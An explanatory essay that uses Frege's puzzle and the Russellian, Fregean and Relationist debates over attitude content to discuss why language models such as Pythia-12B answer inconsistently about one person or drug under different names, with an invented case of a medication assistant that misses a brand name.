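# Explaining language model behaviour by what its states refer to, or by how they are implemented

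## What is to be explained: attitudes, reference and names for the same thing

People explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires. For example, she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Some philosophers of mind think such an explanation need only mention the things and properties that her beliefs and desires are about. Others think it must also mention how she thinks of those things, or how her mind stores what she knows. They disagree most sharply about cases where someone has two names for one thing and does not realise it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes behave in a way that looks very similar.

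In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked Pythia-12B, an open language model from 2023 that is small by current standards, for David Guetta's occupation. It correctly answered "DJ". When they asked for the occupation of Jack Back, which is a pseudonym of Guetta's, it answered "actor".

If the model knew what Guetta does, its answer "actor" is odd, since David Guetta and Jack Back are the same man, with the same job under either name. If it didn't know, its answer "DJ" is odd. We can say that the model knew that David Guetta is a DJ but not that Jack Back is one only if something besides the man and the job distinguishes the two claims. If facts are about people and jobs, both claims state the same fact. Much of the philosophical dispute is over what distinguishes them.

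The single right answer could have been luck. But if either answer was a guess, it was more likely "actor", because the model also gave "actor" for the baseball player Stan Coveleski when the question had one letter of his surname wrong. The model doesn't always do better with the official name. It answered baseball when asked what sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answered soccer when asked about Pepillo II, who is the same man. Nishida and colleagues call the particular string that names a thing its surface form. They tested 13 models on questions in which only the surface form changed, and concluded that memory for facts is "neither purely surface-specific nor fully surface-invariant". In a preliminary run, Pythia-12B gave inconsistent answers on 23.7% of name pairs.

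### The basic terms

A propositional attitude is a state, such as a belief or desire, that is directed at something being the case. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of wanting Australia to win the Ashes, where the attitude is desire and its object is that Australia wins. Fearing that Australia will win is a different attitude to the same object, and it leads to different behaviour. An attitude need not be active, since someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France.

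The referential content of an attitude is what it represents, specified only by the objects it is about and the properties and relations it assigns to them. If someone believes that Pelé was a footballer, the referential content of her belief is that man's having the property of being a footballer. "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" are coreferring names, which means they are different names for the same thing. So the belief she would express by saying "Edson Arantes do Nascimento was a footballer" has the same referential content, whether or not she realises it.

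A rationalising explanation explains what a subject does by citing attitudes that gave her a reason to do it. In the standard example, from *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations* by the philosophers Almotahari and Gray, Frederica phones her neighbour because she believes the neighbour is unhappy and she wants the neighbour to be happy. If Frederica had knocked the phone off the table in a muscle spasm, the spasm would explain the event without giving her a reason for it. Almotahari and Gray use "do" broadly, so that drawing an inference or having an appropriate emotion counts as something a person does for a reason. The explanation of Frederica's call holds even if her belief is false and her neighbour is already happy.

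An implementation fact is a fact about how a system realises an attitude, and is not part of what the attitude represents. Suppose Frederica keeps everything she knows about her neighbour in one bundle, which philosophers call a mental file, and everything she has heard about a certain singer in another. On some views, the fact that there are two files is an implementation fact about her. Much of the philosophical debate is about which facts belong to the content of an attitude and which belong only to its implementation, and the definition doesn't settle this.

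### What a language model is

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are common words or fragments of rarer ones. To produce an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. The computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted by training on a very large body of text. Pythia-12B has about 12 billion of them. The weights normally stay the same from one question to the next. As text passes through the model's layers, the computation produces further numbers, called activations, which change with the input.

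Chalmers lists what one could know about such a network as a computational system: its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history. He suggests that standing attitudes, like the sleeper's belief about Paris, would be in the weights, and active ones in the activations. On this view, if Pythia-12B has anything like a belief that Guetta is a DJ, that belief is in the weights between questions, and a question about Guetta's occupation may or may not make it active.

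An implementation fact about a model would be a fact about how its weights and activations realise some attitude. Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues on a model called GPT-J, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenters corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations one location at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. Apart from the final layer, where an effect was to be expected, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. Their importance is an implementation fact, while what the state represents, if the model has such a state, is that the tower is in Paris. In Guetta's case, the implementation facts would include how the tokenizer splits "Jack Back" into tokens and whether the activations that follow come to resemble those for "David Guetta".

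Beliefs are usually taken to be mental states, and it is highly controversial whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers tries to avoid this controversy with a broader class of "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat might have these, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. One can also doubt that a model's names refer to anything, but people can use names to refer to things without having accurate beliefs about them. According to *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the history of a word's use in a community can largely fix what it refers to, even when the speaker's own beliefs fit something else. Until these doubts are addressed, "believes" and "wants" are best read as shorthand for whatever states play the corresponding part in producing a model's output.

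### Frege's puzzle

Gottlob Frege raised the puzzle in 1892, and philosophers of language usually present it as a puzzle about reports of belief. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent. It seems to follow, by swapping one name for the other, that Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly, which sounds false and which she would deny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* reviews attempts to explain why the inference fails, or why it only appears to fail.

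The puzzle also has a psychological form, in which two beliefs with the same referential content can lead to different actions. This is the form that matters for explaining behaviour. Almotahari and Gray illustrate it with three cases. Frederica, who does not follow popular culture, has no idea that her eccentric neighbour Stefani Germanotta is the singer Lady Gaga.

In Case 1, Frederica believes, as she would put it, that Stefani is unhappy. She wants Stefani to be happy, so she phones to cheer her up.

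In Case 2, Frederica still wants Stefani to be happy, but as far as she can tell, Stefani is doing fine. She believes, perhaps from a radio report, that "Lady Gaga" is unhappy. She has no particular interest in Lady Gaga's welfare and makes no attempt to cheer anybody up.

Case 3 starts like Case 2. Frederica hears the report and does nothing. Later she goes next door, learns that "Stefani" is unhappy, and tries to cheer her up.

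Cases 1 and 2 have the same description if we mention only referential content. In both, Frederica wants a certain woman to be happy and believes that same woman to be unhappy, yet she phones in only one of them. Case 3 raises a further difficulty, about timing. When Frederica knocks on the door, she has had a belief with the right referential content since the broadcast, so it is not obvious what her visit added.

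In Case 2, Frederica lacks the belief that Stefani is Lady Gaga, but reference alone can't describe what she is missing. In terms of reference, the belief represents one woman as identical to herself, and Frederica presumably believes that already, since she would agree that Stefani is Stefani. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about Lois: if coreferring names are interchangeable in reports of belief, then Lois does realise that Superman is Clark Kent, because she realises that Superman is Superman.

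Calling the subject irrational does not work either. Superman's enemy Lex Luthor believes that if Superman is nearby, he should hide. He then notices Clark Kent nearby and stays where he is. If we describe his beliefs only by what they refer to, Lex accepts a conditional and its "if" part but fails to draw the conclusion, which would be an elementary logical error. But Lex could reason perfectly and still not hide, because he does not know that Clark Kent is Superman.

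Lex, Lois and Frederica in Case 2 are all in a Frege case, in which a subject has attitudes about one thing under two guises, or ways of thinking of it, and fails to connect them. Russellians, named after Bertrand Russell, hold that an attitude has only referential content, so the difference between Case 1 and Case 2 lies outside content. Fregeans hold that content also includes senses, which are ways of presenting the things referred to, so Frederica's "Stefani" belief and her "Gaga" belief differ in content. Relationists, the best known of whom is Kit Fine, do without senses and add only coordination to referential content. Two representations of one thing are coordinated when they represent it as the same thing, without a separate judgement of identity.

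The three answers are positions about human minds, and Almotahari and Gray argue about people like Frederica. Any of the answers could fail to apply to Pythia-12B if the model differs from people in a way that the argument relies on.

### An invented case: Norvadine

The Guetta example also falls short as a counterpart to Frederica. Frederica's desire is half of the explanation, whereas a model that answers a quiz question has no obvious aim beyond answering it. A closer match needs a model that aims to bring something about.

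The assistant and the brand name in this example are made up. The assistant runs on a language model and has an instruction to keep a patient off ibuprofen. Norvadine is a brand of ibuprofen that is on sale, and its name occurs in the model's training text, but neither the instruction nor anyone in the conversation mentions that Norvadine is ibuprofen.

The example uses an invented brand name because the failure would be harder to believe with a well-known one. *When helpfulness backfires* tested five models on 50 drugs and reports that all of them had near-perfect recall when matching the drugs' brand names to their generic names. A model that can match the names may still treat a drug differently depending on which name is used, and *TxAgent* (2025), a paper on an AI agent for choosing treatments, cites earlier evidence that models are sensitive to the difference.

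*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) joined meaningless stems to real drug endings and found that models often took the results for real medicines. For example, they treated "dimicillin" as an antibiotic because it ends in "-cillin". For 206 of 653 real drug names, the small model Qwen2.5-7B relied mostly on the ending to pick the drug's definition from a list. A model that had not seen the name "Norvadine" in training might likewise guess a class of drug from its spelling, so the story gives the name a history of use and a place in the training text.

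The case has three variants, which follow Frederica's three cases in order:

- In variant A, the patient says that she is about to take ibuprofen, and the assistant warns her.
- In variant B, she says that she is about to take Norvadine, and the assistant does not warn her.
- In variant C, she says that she is about to take Norvadine and gets no warning. She then says that she is about to take ibuprofen, and the assistant warns her.

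## The Russellian account: explaining by reference alone

Frederica phones her neighbour in Case 1 but not in Case 2, although a Russellian holds that her attitudes have the same contents in both. Almotahari and Gray propose that Case 2 is a harmless exception to the generalisation that explains Case 1, much as a white raven is to the generalisation that ravens are black. They call this view Russellian Exceptionalism.

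### What the account takes for granted

Almotahari and Gray start from realism about attitudes. They assume that people really have beliefs and desires, and that what people do depends on these attitudes in a regular way. These regularities hold because of what goes on at lower levels, such as the neurological or the chemical.

They then use explanation to determine what content is, an approach they call Explanationism. An attitude's content is whatever it has to be for explanations that cite the attitude to be true and to explain something. The distinction between Frederica's thoughts about "Stefani" and her thoughts about "Gaga", however real it is, belongs to content if and only if we cannot explain what people do without it. Content should be just fine-grained enough to state the patterns in what people do.

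The words "no finer" reflect a view about levels of description. Biologists talk about species as well as genes because some patterns are easy to see when described in terms of species, but become long lists of seemingly unrelated alternatives when described in terms of genes. Almotahari and Gray think talk of beliefs has to be worthwhile in the same way. If we described beliefs by every detail of how a brain stores them, we would lose sight of the patterns that make beliefs worth talking about.

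The account also assumes that we explain an act by bringing it under a lawlike generalisation, and that generalisations about attitudes are ceteris paribus, meaning that they hold other things being equal and so tolerate some exceptions. Someone who wants her friend to be happy and believes that her friend is unhappy may still not phone, because she herself has fallen asleep. Nobody would conclude that such wants and beliefs have nothing to do with phoning. Almotahari and Gray think these assumptions are widely shared but not compulsory. In an earlier paper, *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws* (2020), they note, for example, that one could let cognitive science settle what content is, rather than the everyday explanations they rely on.

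### Generalisation (R) and the two cases

If content is only referential content, then the generalisations that explain action should mention only people, kinds of attitude such as belief and desire, and what those attitudes represent. For Frederica, Almotahari and Gray offer a generalisation that they label (R). In slightly simpler words than theirs, it is:

> (R) Other things being equal, anyone who wants y to be happy and believes y to be unhappy will try to cheer y up.

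The letter y stands for a person, whatever anyone calls her. When y is Frederica's neighbour, (R) implies that, other things being equal, Frederica will try to cheer Stefani/Gaga up if she wants Stefani/Gaga to be happy and believes Stefani/Gaga to be unhappy. The slash means that either name would do, whether or not Frederica knows that both belong to one woman. In Case 1 Frederica has the desire and the belief, and she phones, so (R) explains what she does.

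Almotahari and Gray's Russellianism is a thesis about the attitudes, not about the sentences that report them. So even if it sounds wrong to say that in Case 2 Frederica believes Stefani to be unhappy, that does not count against (R). Another view, about belief reports, has the same name. Heck (2014), in *Intuition and the Substitution Argument*, states it as two principles. Verbs such as "believes" relate a thinker to whatever the "that"-clause stands for, and the clause stands for a proposition made up of the things and properties in question. On this view, Lois does believe that Clark Kent can fly. Almotahari and Gray do not need this conclusion. If "believes that" in ordinary English also conveys how someone thinks of a thing, they ask us to read (R) as using the words in a narrower, technical sense.

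Even in the technical sense, Case 2 looks like a counterexample, because Frederica meets both conditions in (R) but doesn't try to cheer anyone up.

The phrase "other things being equal" does not obviously help. The earlier paper by Almotahari and Gray has a parallel example in which Fred wants his elderly neighbour, Samuel Clemens, to think well of him. When a friend tells him that Clemens is vain, Fred writes Clemens a flattering letter. When the friend says instead that Twain is vain, Fred writes nothing, because he doesn't know that Clemens is Mark Twain. We can suppose that in the second version Fred is not drunk or tired and has nothing more urgent to do. Everything is then equal except the name his friend uses. Fregeans conclude that generalisations like (R) are false, and that we need contents that distinguish the two names.

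### White ravens

The Russellian reply depends on how generalisations in other fields allow for exceptions. Other things being equal, ravens are black. An albino raven does not refute this generalisation, because its unusual genes interrupt the usual connection between being a raven and being black. We have to mention genes to say what is unusual about the bird, since it belongs to the same species as a black raven. So an exception to a generalisation at one level can be abnormal in a way that we can describe only at a lower level.

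Almotahari and Gray argue that a set of generalisations can explain more when each of them has some exceptions. They take an example from the philosopher Bernhard Nickel. We could replace "ravens are black" with a statement that anything with certain genes is black, and albino ravens would not be exceptions to it. We could likewise replace "ravens have two wings" with a statement about a partly different set of genes. Almotahari and Gray answer that these stricter statements hide a connection between the two traits. Natural selection on ravens produced and sustains both, and black feathers are useful to a raven partly because of its other traits, such as its wings and eyes. We can see that the two patterns depend on each other when we describe both as patterns among ravens. Almotahari and Gray acknowledge that not everyone accepts this picture of species, but they hope that their general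 point does not depend on it.

In the analogy, having attitudes with certain referential contents corresponds to being a raven, and the way a mind implements those attitudes corresponds to the bird's genes. Frederica in Case 2 has the desire and the belief that (R) mentions, just as the albino is a raven. But she has them in an unusual way, which we can specify only by describing how her mind implements them.

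Russellians commonly treat belief as a relation between a believer, a referential content and a third item by which the believer grasps the content. Almotahari and Gray cite Nathan Salmon's book *Frege's Puzzle* (1986) for this third item, which Salmon calls a guise and others call a notion or a concept. So Russellians can agree that Frederica thinks of her neighbour under two guises and deny only that the guises are part of what she thinks. Almotahari and Gray add that generalisations like (R) should not mention guises either, for the same reason that "ravens are black" does not mention genes.

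### Coordination

Case 2 is abnormal because Frederica's desire and belief are not coordinated. Almotahari and Gray define two representations of the same object as coordinated if and only if the way they represent it directly encodes that it is the same object.

In logical notation, for example, we can infer from "a is tall" and "a is rich" that someone is both tall and rich, because the repeated letter makes both sentences about one person. We cannot infer this from "a is tall" and "b is rich" without the further premise that a is b, even if a and b are the same person. Frederica's attitudes are like the first pair of sentences in Case 1 and like the second pair in Case 2, where she lacks the further premise.

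Philosophers disagree about what coordination in the mind consists in. Someone who thinks the mind has its own language could say that two representations are coordinated when they use the same mental word. Almotahari and Gray do not commit to this or any other account. They need only the claim that coordination is a matter of implementation rather than content, which Fregeans and Relationists deny.

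### The principle of Exceptionalism

With coordination defined, Almotahari and Gray can state exactly which cases they treat as exceptions. Take any person and any explanatory generalisation about attitudes, and suppose that:

1. the generalisation requires certain attitudes to be about the same thing;
2. the person meets the generalisation's "if" part, but with attitudes that are not coordinated where the generalisation requires them to be about the same thing;
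3. the person does not do what its "then" part leads us to expect.

Such a person is not, for that reason, a counterexample to the generalisation. (R) satisfies the first condition because y stands for both the person someone wants to be happy and the person she believes to be unhappy. Frederica satisfies the other two conditions in Case 2.

The principle would not apply if Frederica's desire and belief were coordinated and she still did nothing. A defender of (R) would then have to find some other interference, such as a broken phone. The principle also does not make (R) an explanation of why she does nothing in Case 2. To explain her inaction, Almotahari and Gray cite implementation as well as content.

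They also insist that being in a Frege case does not by itself make someone abnormal. Attitudes are normal or abnormal only in relation to a particular generalisation. The same is true of an albino raven, although we call it abnormal without adding "with respect to colour". It has two wings for the same reason that any raven does, so it is a normal instance of the generalisation about wings. Similarly, attitudes that are abnormal in relation to (R) can explain, in the ordinary way, other things that Frederica does. For example, her belief that Lady Gaga is unhappy, together with her belief that a friend would want to know, can explain why she tells the friend.

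Something can also fit a generalisation in an abnormal way. If someone paints an albino raven black, the bird is a black raven, but it is not black because it is a raven. Similarly, (R) explains why someone tries to cheer up her neighbour only if she has the attitudes in the normal way; having them and making the attempt is not enough.

So far the analogy shows that the Russellian position is coherent, but not that it is true. In their earlier paper, Almotahari and Gray themselves raise the objection that Exceptionalism looks like "an egregious form of special pleading". They have promised to base their theory of content on the best explanations. If they dismiss Case 2 because it does not suit referential content, they are using their theory to judge which explanations are best. To answer this objection, they need a reason, independent of Russellianism, to regard a lack of coordination as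 abnormal in relation to (R). They look for one in how people normally come to have attitudes that together give them a reason to act.

### Fodor's version

Almotahari and Gray took their inspiration from Jerry Fodor's book *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton 1997) describes Fodor as trying to reconcile a computational model of the mind with the view that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations to the world. On that view, it is hard to see how thoughts about one woman under two names could differ in content, so Frege cases were a serious problem for him.

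The usual example in this debate is Oedipus, who wants not to marry his mother but tries to marry Jocasta, who is his mother. Schneider, in *Direct Reference, Psychological Explanation, and Frege Cases*, sets out the generalisation that Oedipus's case threatens: other things being equal, people who believe they shouldn't marry their mother, and don't want to, will try to avoid it. If we describe Oedipus's attitudes by reference alone, he has the belief and the desire, but he tries to do what he wants to avoid.

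Fodor responded that psychology is entitled to treat such people as exceptions. *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?* (Aydede and Robbins, 2001) quotes his reasoning at length and criticises it. Suppose Smith wants one thing and does not want another, without knowing that they are the same thing. Then even if he acts sensibly, he will satisfy his desires only by accident. But sensible behaviour regularly succeeds, and Fodor thought no serious psychology could treat this as an accident. He concluded that psychology has to assume people generally know the identities that matter to what they are doing.

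Fodor turned this thought into the principle that agents are normally in "epistemic equilibrium" about the facts on which they act, meaning that they would not act differently even if they knew everything God knows. Oedipus would have acted differently, so he is not in equilibrium.

Aydede and Robbins argue that this principle cannot do what Fodor wants on either reading of "normally". If it means "usually", the principle is plausible but does not exclude Oedipus, who was ignorant of an important identity when he killed his father and when he married his mother, but was presumably well enough informed on most other occasions. If "normally" instead sets a standard, so that an agent counts as normal only if further information would not change her choice, Oedipus fails it. But it would be absurd to conclude that psychology does not apply to him at all, since his story moves us because he is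 like us. If we say only that he was abnormal on those two occasions, we are calling him an exception because he was in a Frege case, but Fodor was supposed to argue that Frege cases are exceptions.

One premise of Fodor's argument for the principle is that you cannot choose one option over another unless you believe you would still prefer it if you knew all the facts. Aydede and Robbins reply with examples of risky choices. Suppose that someone with a potentially fatal mint allergy, who would also like to avoid cholesterol, has to choose between two sweets. He believes that the orange ones contain cholesterol but no mint, and that the green ones probably contain neither, though he thinks there is a one in ten chance that they contain mint. It is rational for him to take an orange sweet, even though he thinks he would probably take a green one if he knew all the facts. This seems to be a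 decisive counterexample to the premise as stated, since people often accept a drawback to avoid a danger they think unlikely.

When Aydede and Robbins put such objections to Fodor in correspondence, he answered that the principle itself holds only other things being equal. They found this unsatisfactory because the principle was supposed to help determine when other things are equal in psychology. They also have a simpler explanation of why sensible behaviour usually succeeds, which is that sensible people act on beliefs that tend to be well justified and therefore tend to be true. This explanation does not require psychology to exclude Frege cases. Aydede and Robbins think a psychology with finer contents would do better than Fodor's, because it could explain why Oedipus fails as well as why people usually succeed.

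They admit that this advantage depends on having a workable account of finer contents, which Fodor had long argued was not available. Fodor instead proposed explaining Frege cases below the level of content, by differences between the mental words involved. Almotahari and Gray agree with him that facts below the level of content matter here. But they say they are not sure how his argument for treating Frege cases as exceptions is meant to work and, as far as they understand it, they sympathise with its critics, so their view needs a different argument.

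### Braun's version

David Braun also defended the Russellian position in papers from 2000 and 2001. Unlike Almotahari and Gray, he defended Russellianism about attitude reports as well. In *Russellianism and Explanation* (2001), he takes up the Substitution Objection, which is that swapping names, as in the reports about Lois, can make a true report false.

Braun's *Russellianism and Prediction* (2001) deals with an objection closer to the explanation of action. If Lucy wants Twain to autograph her book, then according to Russellianism about reports she also wants Clemens to autograph it, even if she says "I do not want Clemens to autograph my book". Michael Devitt and Mark Richard objected that we use such reports to predict what people will do, and that we could not if Russellianism were true. Suppose someone introduces Twain to Lucy as "Samuel Clemens". We would expect her to hold out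 her book if we relied on the report that she wants Clemens to autograph it, but she may well keep it in her bag.

Braun rejected the objection. As Almotahari and Gray point out, he considered whether people believe propositions in "matching" ways, an idea close to coordination. The way Lucy thinks of the man whose autograph she wants does not match the way she thinks of the man in front of her. A Russellian can therefore accept that the report about Clemens is true and still expect her not to ask, as long as they consider how she holds her attitudes as well as what they are about.

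### Whether people in Frege cases are behaving rationally

Calling Frege cases abnormal may seem to imply that the people in them behave irrationally or unintelligibly. D. Arjo objected in 1996 that this is plainly false of Oedipus, whose behaviour "seems perfectly rational and understandable", unlike that of someone who has taken LSD or suffered a blow to the head. Aydede and Robbins similarly distinguish acting reasonably on the information one has from acting on beliefs that are all true. Oedipus acted on a false belief, but that doesn't make him irrational in the ordinary sense.

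Almotahari and Gray agree with Arjo about Oedipus. They are not sure Fodor meant that attitudes cannot explain what such people do, but they think that claim would be very implausible, and their own view does not imply it. Oedipus is an exception to the generalisation about people who want to avoid marrying their mothers, but he is a normal instance of others. For example, other things being equal, anyone who wants to marry someone and believes that she wants to marry him will propose to her. That generalisation uses only what his attitudes refer to, and it explains his proposal by attitudes that gave him a reason to propose.

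This is a good answer to the charge that Exceptionalism makes Oedipus unintelligible. It also improves on the idea that he was abnormal on certain occasions, because the same proposal can be an exception to one generalisation and an ordinary instance of another. But the answer explains what Oedipus did but doesn't explain why he failed to avoid marrying his mother, or why Frederica failed to phone. Some of Fodor's critics thought that a purely referential psychology could not explain such failures.

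J. C. Wakefield argued in a 2002 paper that explanations of why people do not act belong to the psychology of attitudes, just as explanations of action do. Almotahari and Gray reply that it is telling that the critics had to turn to generalisations about when people do not act. They hold that only rationalising explanations, which explain what a person does by attitudes that gave her a reason to do it, settle what belongs to content, and these generalisations do not explain anything in that way. They add that Wakefield's argument depends on the assumption that whatever follows from the laws of this psychology is also one of its laws, which they find implausible. Their reply has force only if we accept the special status they give to rationalising explanations. It is natural to say that Frederica stayed at home because she didn't know that the woman on the radio was her neighbour, and someone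 who thinks this is as good a psychological explanation as any other will not be persuaded.

Aydede and Robbins also worry that exceptions can be claimed too easily. If any awkward case can count as an exception, the law that one thing causes another amounts only to the claim that it does so unless it doesn't. They suggest that we might allow exceptions only in fairly rare cases that involve some kind of pathology, and they don't think that Frege cases qualify. The principle of Exceptionalism partly meets this worry, because it specifies in advance which cases are exceptions, so not every failure to act counts as one. But the raven analogy is weakest here, because an albino raven has a genetic defect, whereas nothing need have gone wrong in Frederica's mind for her never to have learned that her neighbour is a famous singer.

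## Fregean and Relationist accounts: putting more into content

Fregeans treat Case 2 as a counterexample to (R) and conclude that content is finer-grained than reference, so they do not have to find anything abnormal about Frederica. On their view, she has different beliefs in the two cases. Her belief in Case 1 presents her neighbour through one sense, which we can call her "Stefani"-sense, and her belief in Case 2 presents the same woman through another, her "Gaga"-sense.

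Content still includes reference when senses are added to it. On the Fregean picture, as Almotahari and Gray describe it, we can recover what a representation refers to from its sense. According to *Frege on Indexicals*, this is because Frege thinks a sense determines a thing by presenting it. Frege often used descriptions to specify particular senses. In that style, Frederica's "Stefani"-sense might be "my eccentric neighbour" and her "Gaga"-sense might be "the singer they mentioned on the radio".

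### Why the law mentions no particular sense

A Fregean might replace (R) with a law about the "Stefani"-sense, but Almotahari and Gray point out that this would be much too narrow. If Frederica had wanted "Lady Gaga" to be happy, the radio report would have led her to try to comfort the singer, other things being equal. We would then need another law for the "Gaga"-sense, and one for every other way that anyone has of thinking of anyone else, and none of these laws would state the pattern they share.

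What matters in Case 1 is that the same sense occurs in both the desire and the belief. The Fregean generalisation, again in slightly simpler words than Almotahari and Gray's, is therefore:

> (F) Other things being equal, if someone wants y to be happy and believes y to be unhappy, and both attitudes present y through the same sense s, that person will try to cheer y up.

In (F), s can be any sense. In Case 1 it is Frederica's "Stefani"-sense, and (F) explains her call. In Case 2 her desire and her belief present the neighbour through different senses, so (F) does not apply and her inaction is not an exception to it. (F) also fits the timing in Case 3, since Frederica has no belief with the same sense as her desire until she goes next door.

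### Relational and Substantive Fregeanism

(F) mentions senses, but it uses only the fact that two of them are the same. Almotahari and Gray call someone a Relational Fregean if all the generalisations she needs are like this. A Substantive Fregean thinks that some generalisations also depend on what a sense is like. Almotahari and Gray think Michael Devitt and Mark Sainsbury may be Relational Fregeans, though they don't claim that anyone describes himself that way. They introduced the label because Fregeans had not been explicit about which of these views they held.

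Frederica gives us no reason to be Substantive Fregeans, since (F) covers her behaviour. Some people find a reason in indexical thoughts, which we express with words like "I" and "now". In *Minimal Fregeanism*, Gray adapts an example from John Perry. A bear attacks Smith while Jones looks on. Both want Smith to be unharmed and believe that Smith is in danger, but Smith curls up and Jones shouts at the bear. We can give Jones counterparts of all Smith's relevant beliefs, including the belief that Smith will probably be safe if Smith curls up, and coordinate them with one another in the same pattern. Jones still has no reason to curl up. So something besides reference and coordination seems to affect what each of them has reason to do.

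Gray varies the case to address two other explanations of why Smith and Jones act differently: that they see different things, and that only Smith is afraid for herself. In one version, both wear blindfolds, the bear is silent, and a friend tells them that it is about to attack Smith. In another, there is no bear, and Smith is about to step in mud that would dirty her new boots. Smith pauses, while Jones calls out a warning, and it is hard to see what emotion would explain that difference.

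Another reason comes from a priori knowledge, knowledge that doesn't depend on evidence about the world. On David Chalmers's view, someone might work out by reflection alone that if the stuff in rivers and lakes is a certain compound, then water is that compound. She could not work out the corresponding claim about H2O by reflection alone. Her "water" thoughts and her "H2O" thoughts might have the same reference and the same pattern of coordination, so Chalmers explains the difference with a kind of sense.

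Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and Ofra Magidor doubt that indexical thoughts have a special status, arguing that the supposed examples are ordinary Frege cases. Gray replies that they offer no theory of ordinary Frege cases, so their scepticism cannot show that reference and coordination are enough. Indexical cases also seem to differ in structure from ordinary Frege cases. Suppose a stargazer thinks of Venus as "Hesperus" and looks for it in the evening. If we replaced all her "Hesperus" thoughts with matching "Phosphorus" thoughts, she would still look for it in the evening. But if we replaced all Smith's "I" thoughts with matching "that person" thoughts, she would no longer have the same reason to curl up.

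The sceptics have not explained this difference away. But as Gray acknowledges, the difference could be in how Smith and Jones think of the bear, so it does not show that Smith's way of thinking of herself is what matters.

### The argument that Relational Fregeanism collapses

Almotahari and Gray argue that a Relational Fregean has no good reason to keep senses in content and should become a Relationist. Their argument has three premises:

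1. Content includes only what we need in order to state the generalisations that characteristically explain what people do.
2. Where those generalisations mention senses, they depend only on whether the senses are the same or different.
3. For a Fregean, two representations of a thing have the same sense exactly when they are coordinated, so we can state the same generalisations by mentioning coordination instead.

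It follows that content includes coordination but not senses. Senses might still exist, but as part of how a mind implements coordination.

The first premise is Explanationism, and the second is what makes someone a Relational Fregean. We can test whether the second is plausible with an example from Gray's *Relational Approaches to Frege's Puzzle*. Sally grew up with Robert Zimmerman and doesn't realise that he is the singer Bob Dylan. Suppose we swap the senses of her "Zimmerman" thoughts and her "Dylan" thoughts, but keep all her attitudes and the coordination between them the same. If it matters what those senses are like, the swap should sometimes give her a reason to do something different. Gray finds it plausible that there would be no real change, at least if we leave aside first-person thoughts and thoughts about things she can point to.

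A Fregean could object that two representations can be coordinated only because of something about each of them. Gray answers that whether two people are soulmates depends on what each of them is like, even if they have never met, but whether they are married depends on what has happened between them, and we can't find that out by studying their personalities. Fregeans think coordination is like being soulmates, while Relationists think it is like being married. Since some relations are like marriage, the Fregean needs a reason to think that coordination isn't one of them.

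The Relationist generalisation is:

> (C) Other things being equal, anyone who wants y to be happy and believes y to be unhappy, where the two attitudes' representations of y are semantically coordinated, will try to cheer y up.

Russellians, Fregeans and Relationists can all talk about coordination, but semantic coordination is coordination as Relationists understand it, a basic part of content that does not depend on any features the representations have individually.

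### Fine's coordination schemes

Kit Fine developed the best-known version of Relationism in his book *Semantic Relationism* (2007), which starts with variables in logic. The formulas x > 0 and y > 0 seem to mean the same, since they differ only in the choice of letter, and this suggests that x and y have the same meaning. But x > x is false for every number, while x > y is true for some pairs of numbers, which suggests that x and y have different meanings.

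Fine's solution is that x and y have the same meaning individually, because each ranges over the same numbers, but differ in how their occurrences are related. Two occurrences of x must take the same number, whereas an occurrence of x and an occurrence of y need not. We cannot work out these relations from what each letter means on its own.

Unlike a variable, a name already refers to a particular thing. Fine extends his idea to names and thoughts by keeping the Russellian's propositions, which consist of things and properties, and adding a coordination scheme. The scheme groups together the occurrences of a thing that a person's attitudes represent as the same.

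We can apply this to Frederica by writing G for her neighbour, with subscripts only to keep track of where the neighbour occurs:

- Frederica wants: ⟨G₁, being happy⟩
- Frederica believes: ⟨G₂, being unhappy⟩

In Case 1 the two occurrences are linked, so the scheme has one group, {G₁, G₂}. In Case 2 they are not linked, so it has two groups, {G₁} and {G₂}. The propositions are the same in both cases and would be true in the same circumstances. But the "if" part of (C) is true of Frederica only when both occurrences are in the same group.

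Gray gives a longer example with three sentences: "Zimmerman was born in Minnesota", "Dylan was born in Minnesota" and "Dylan is a folk singer". The first two express the same Russellian proposition. The scheme links the man's occurrences in the second and third sentences to each other but not to his occurrence in the first. So someone who accepts all three can infer that a folk singer was born in Minnesota, but only because she accepts the second. On Fine's view, we therefore cannot work out the whole content of several beliefs by adding up the contents of each, because that would leave out the links between them.

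Fine sometimes treats coordination schemes as just a convenient way to describe what he calls semantic requirements. In Case 2, there are semantic requirements that Frederica's desire be about G and that her belief be about G, but there is no requirement that they be about the same person. Fine holds that the logical consequences of semantic requirements need not be semantic requirements themselves, so on his view the first two requirements do not give rise to the third, though one would expect them to.

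The idea is less strange when we apply it to understanding a sentence. Suppose someone says, "When Dylan went electric, he was living in New York," and means Dylan by "he". A listener who thinks "he" is some other man has misunderstood the sentence. If the speaker had said "Zimmerman" instead of "he", a listener who didn't know that Dylan and Zimmerman are the same man, and took them for two, could still have understood the sentence perfectly well.

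### What each view predicts and still has to explain

Russellians, Fregeans and Relationists all expect Frederica to phone in Case 1 and to do nothing in Case 2, so her behaviour alone cannot show who is right. They disagree about why she does nothing in Case 2. According to Russellians, she has attitudes with all the contents that (R) mentions, but in an abnormal way. According to Fregeans and Relationists, her attitudes lack the contents that (F) or (C) mentions. Fregeans and Relationists therefore have no exception to defend, but they must explain what they have added to content.

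Fregeans need to explain what senses are. Most philosophers gave up the idea that senses are descriptions after Saul Kripke criticised it. Some Fregeans proposed instead that two representations share a sense when they get their reference in the same way. A name, for example, might get its reference through a chain of communication that goes back to when someone first gave the name to its bearer.

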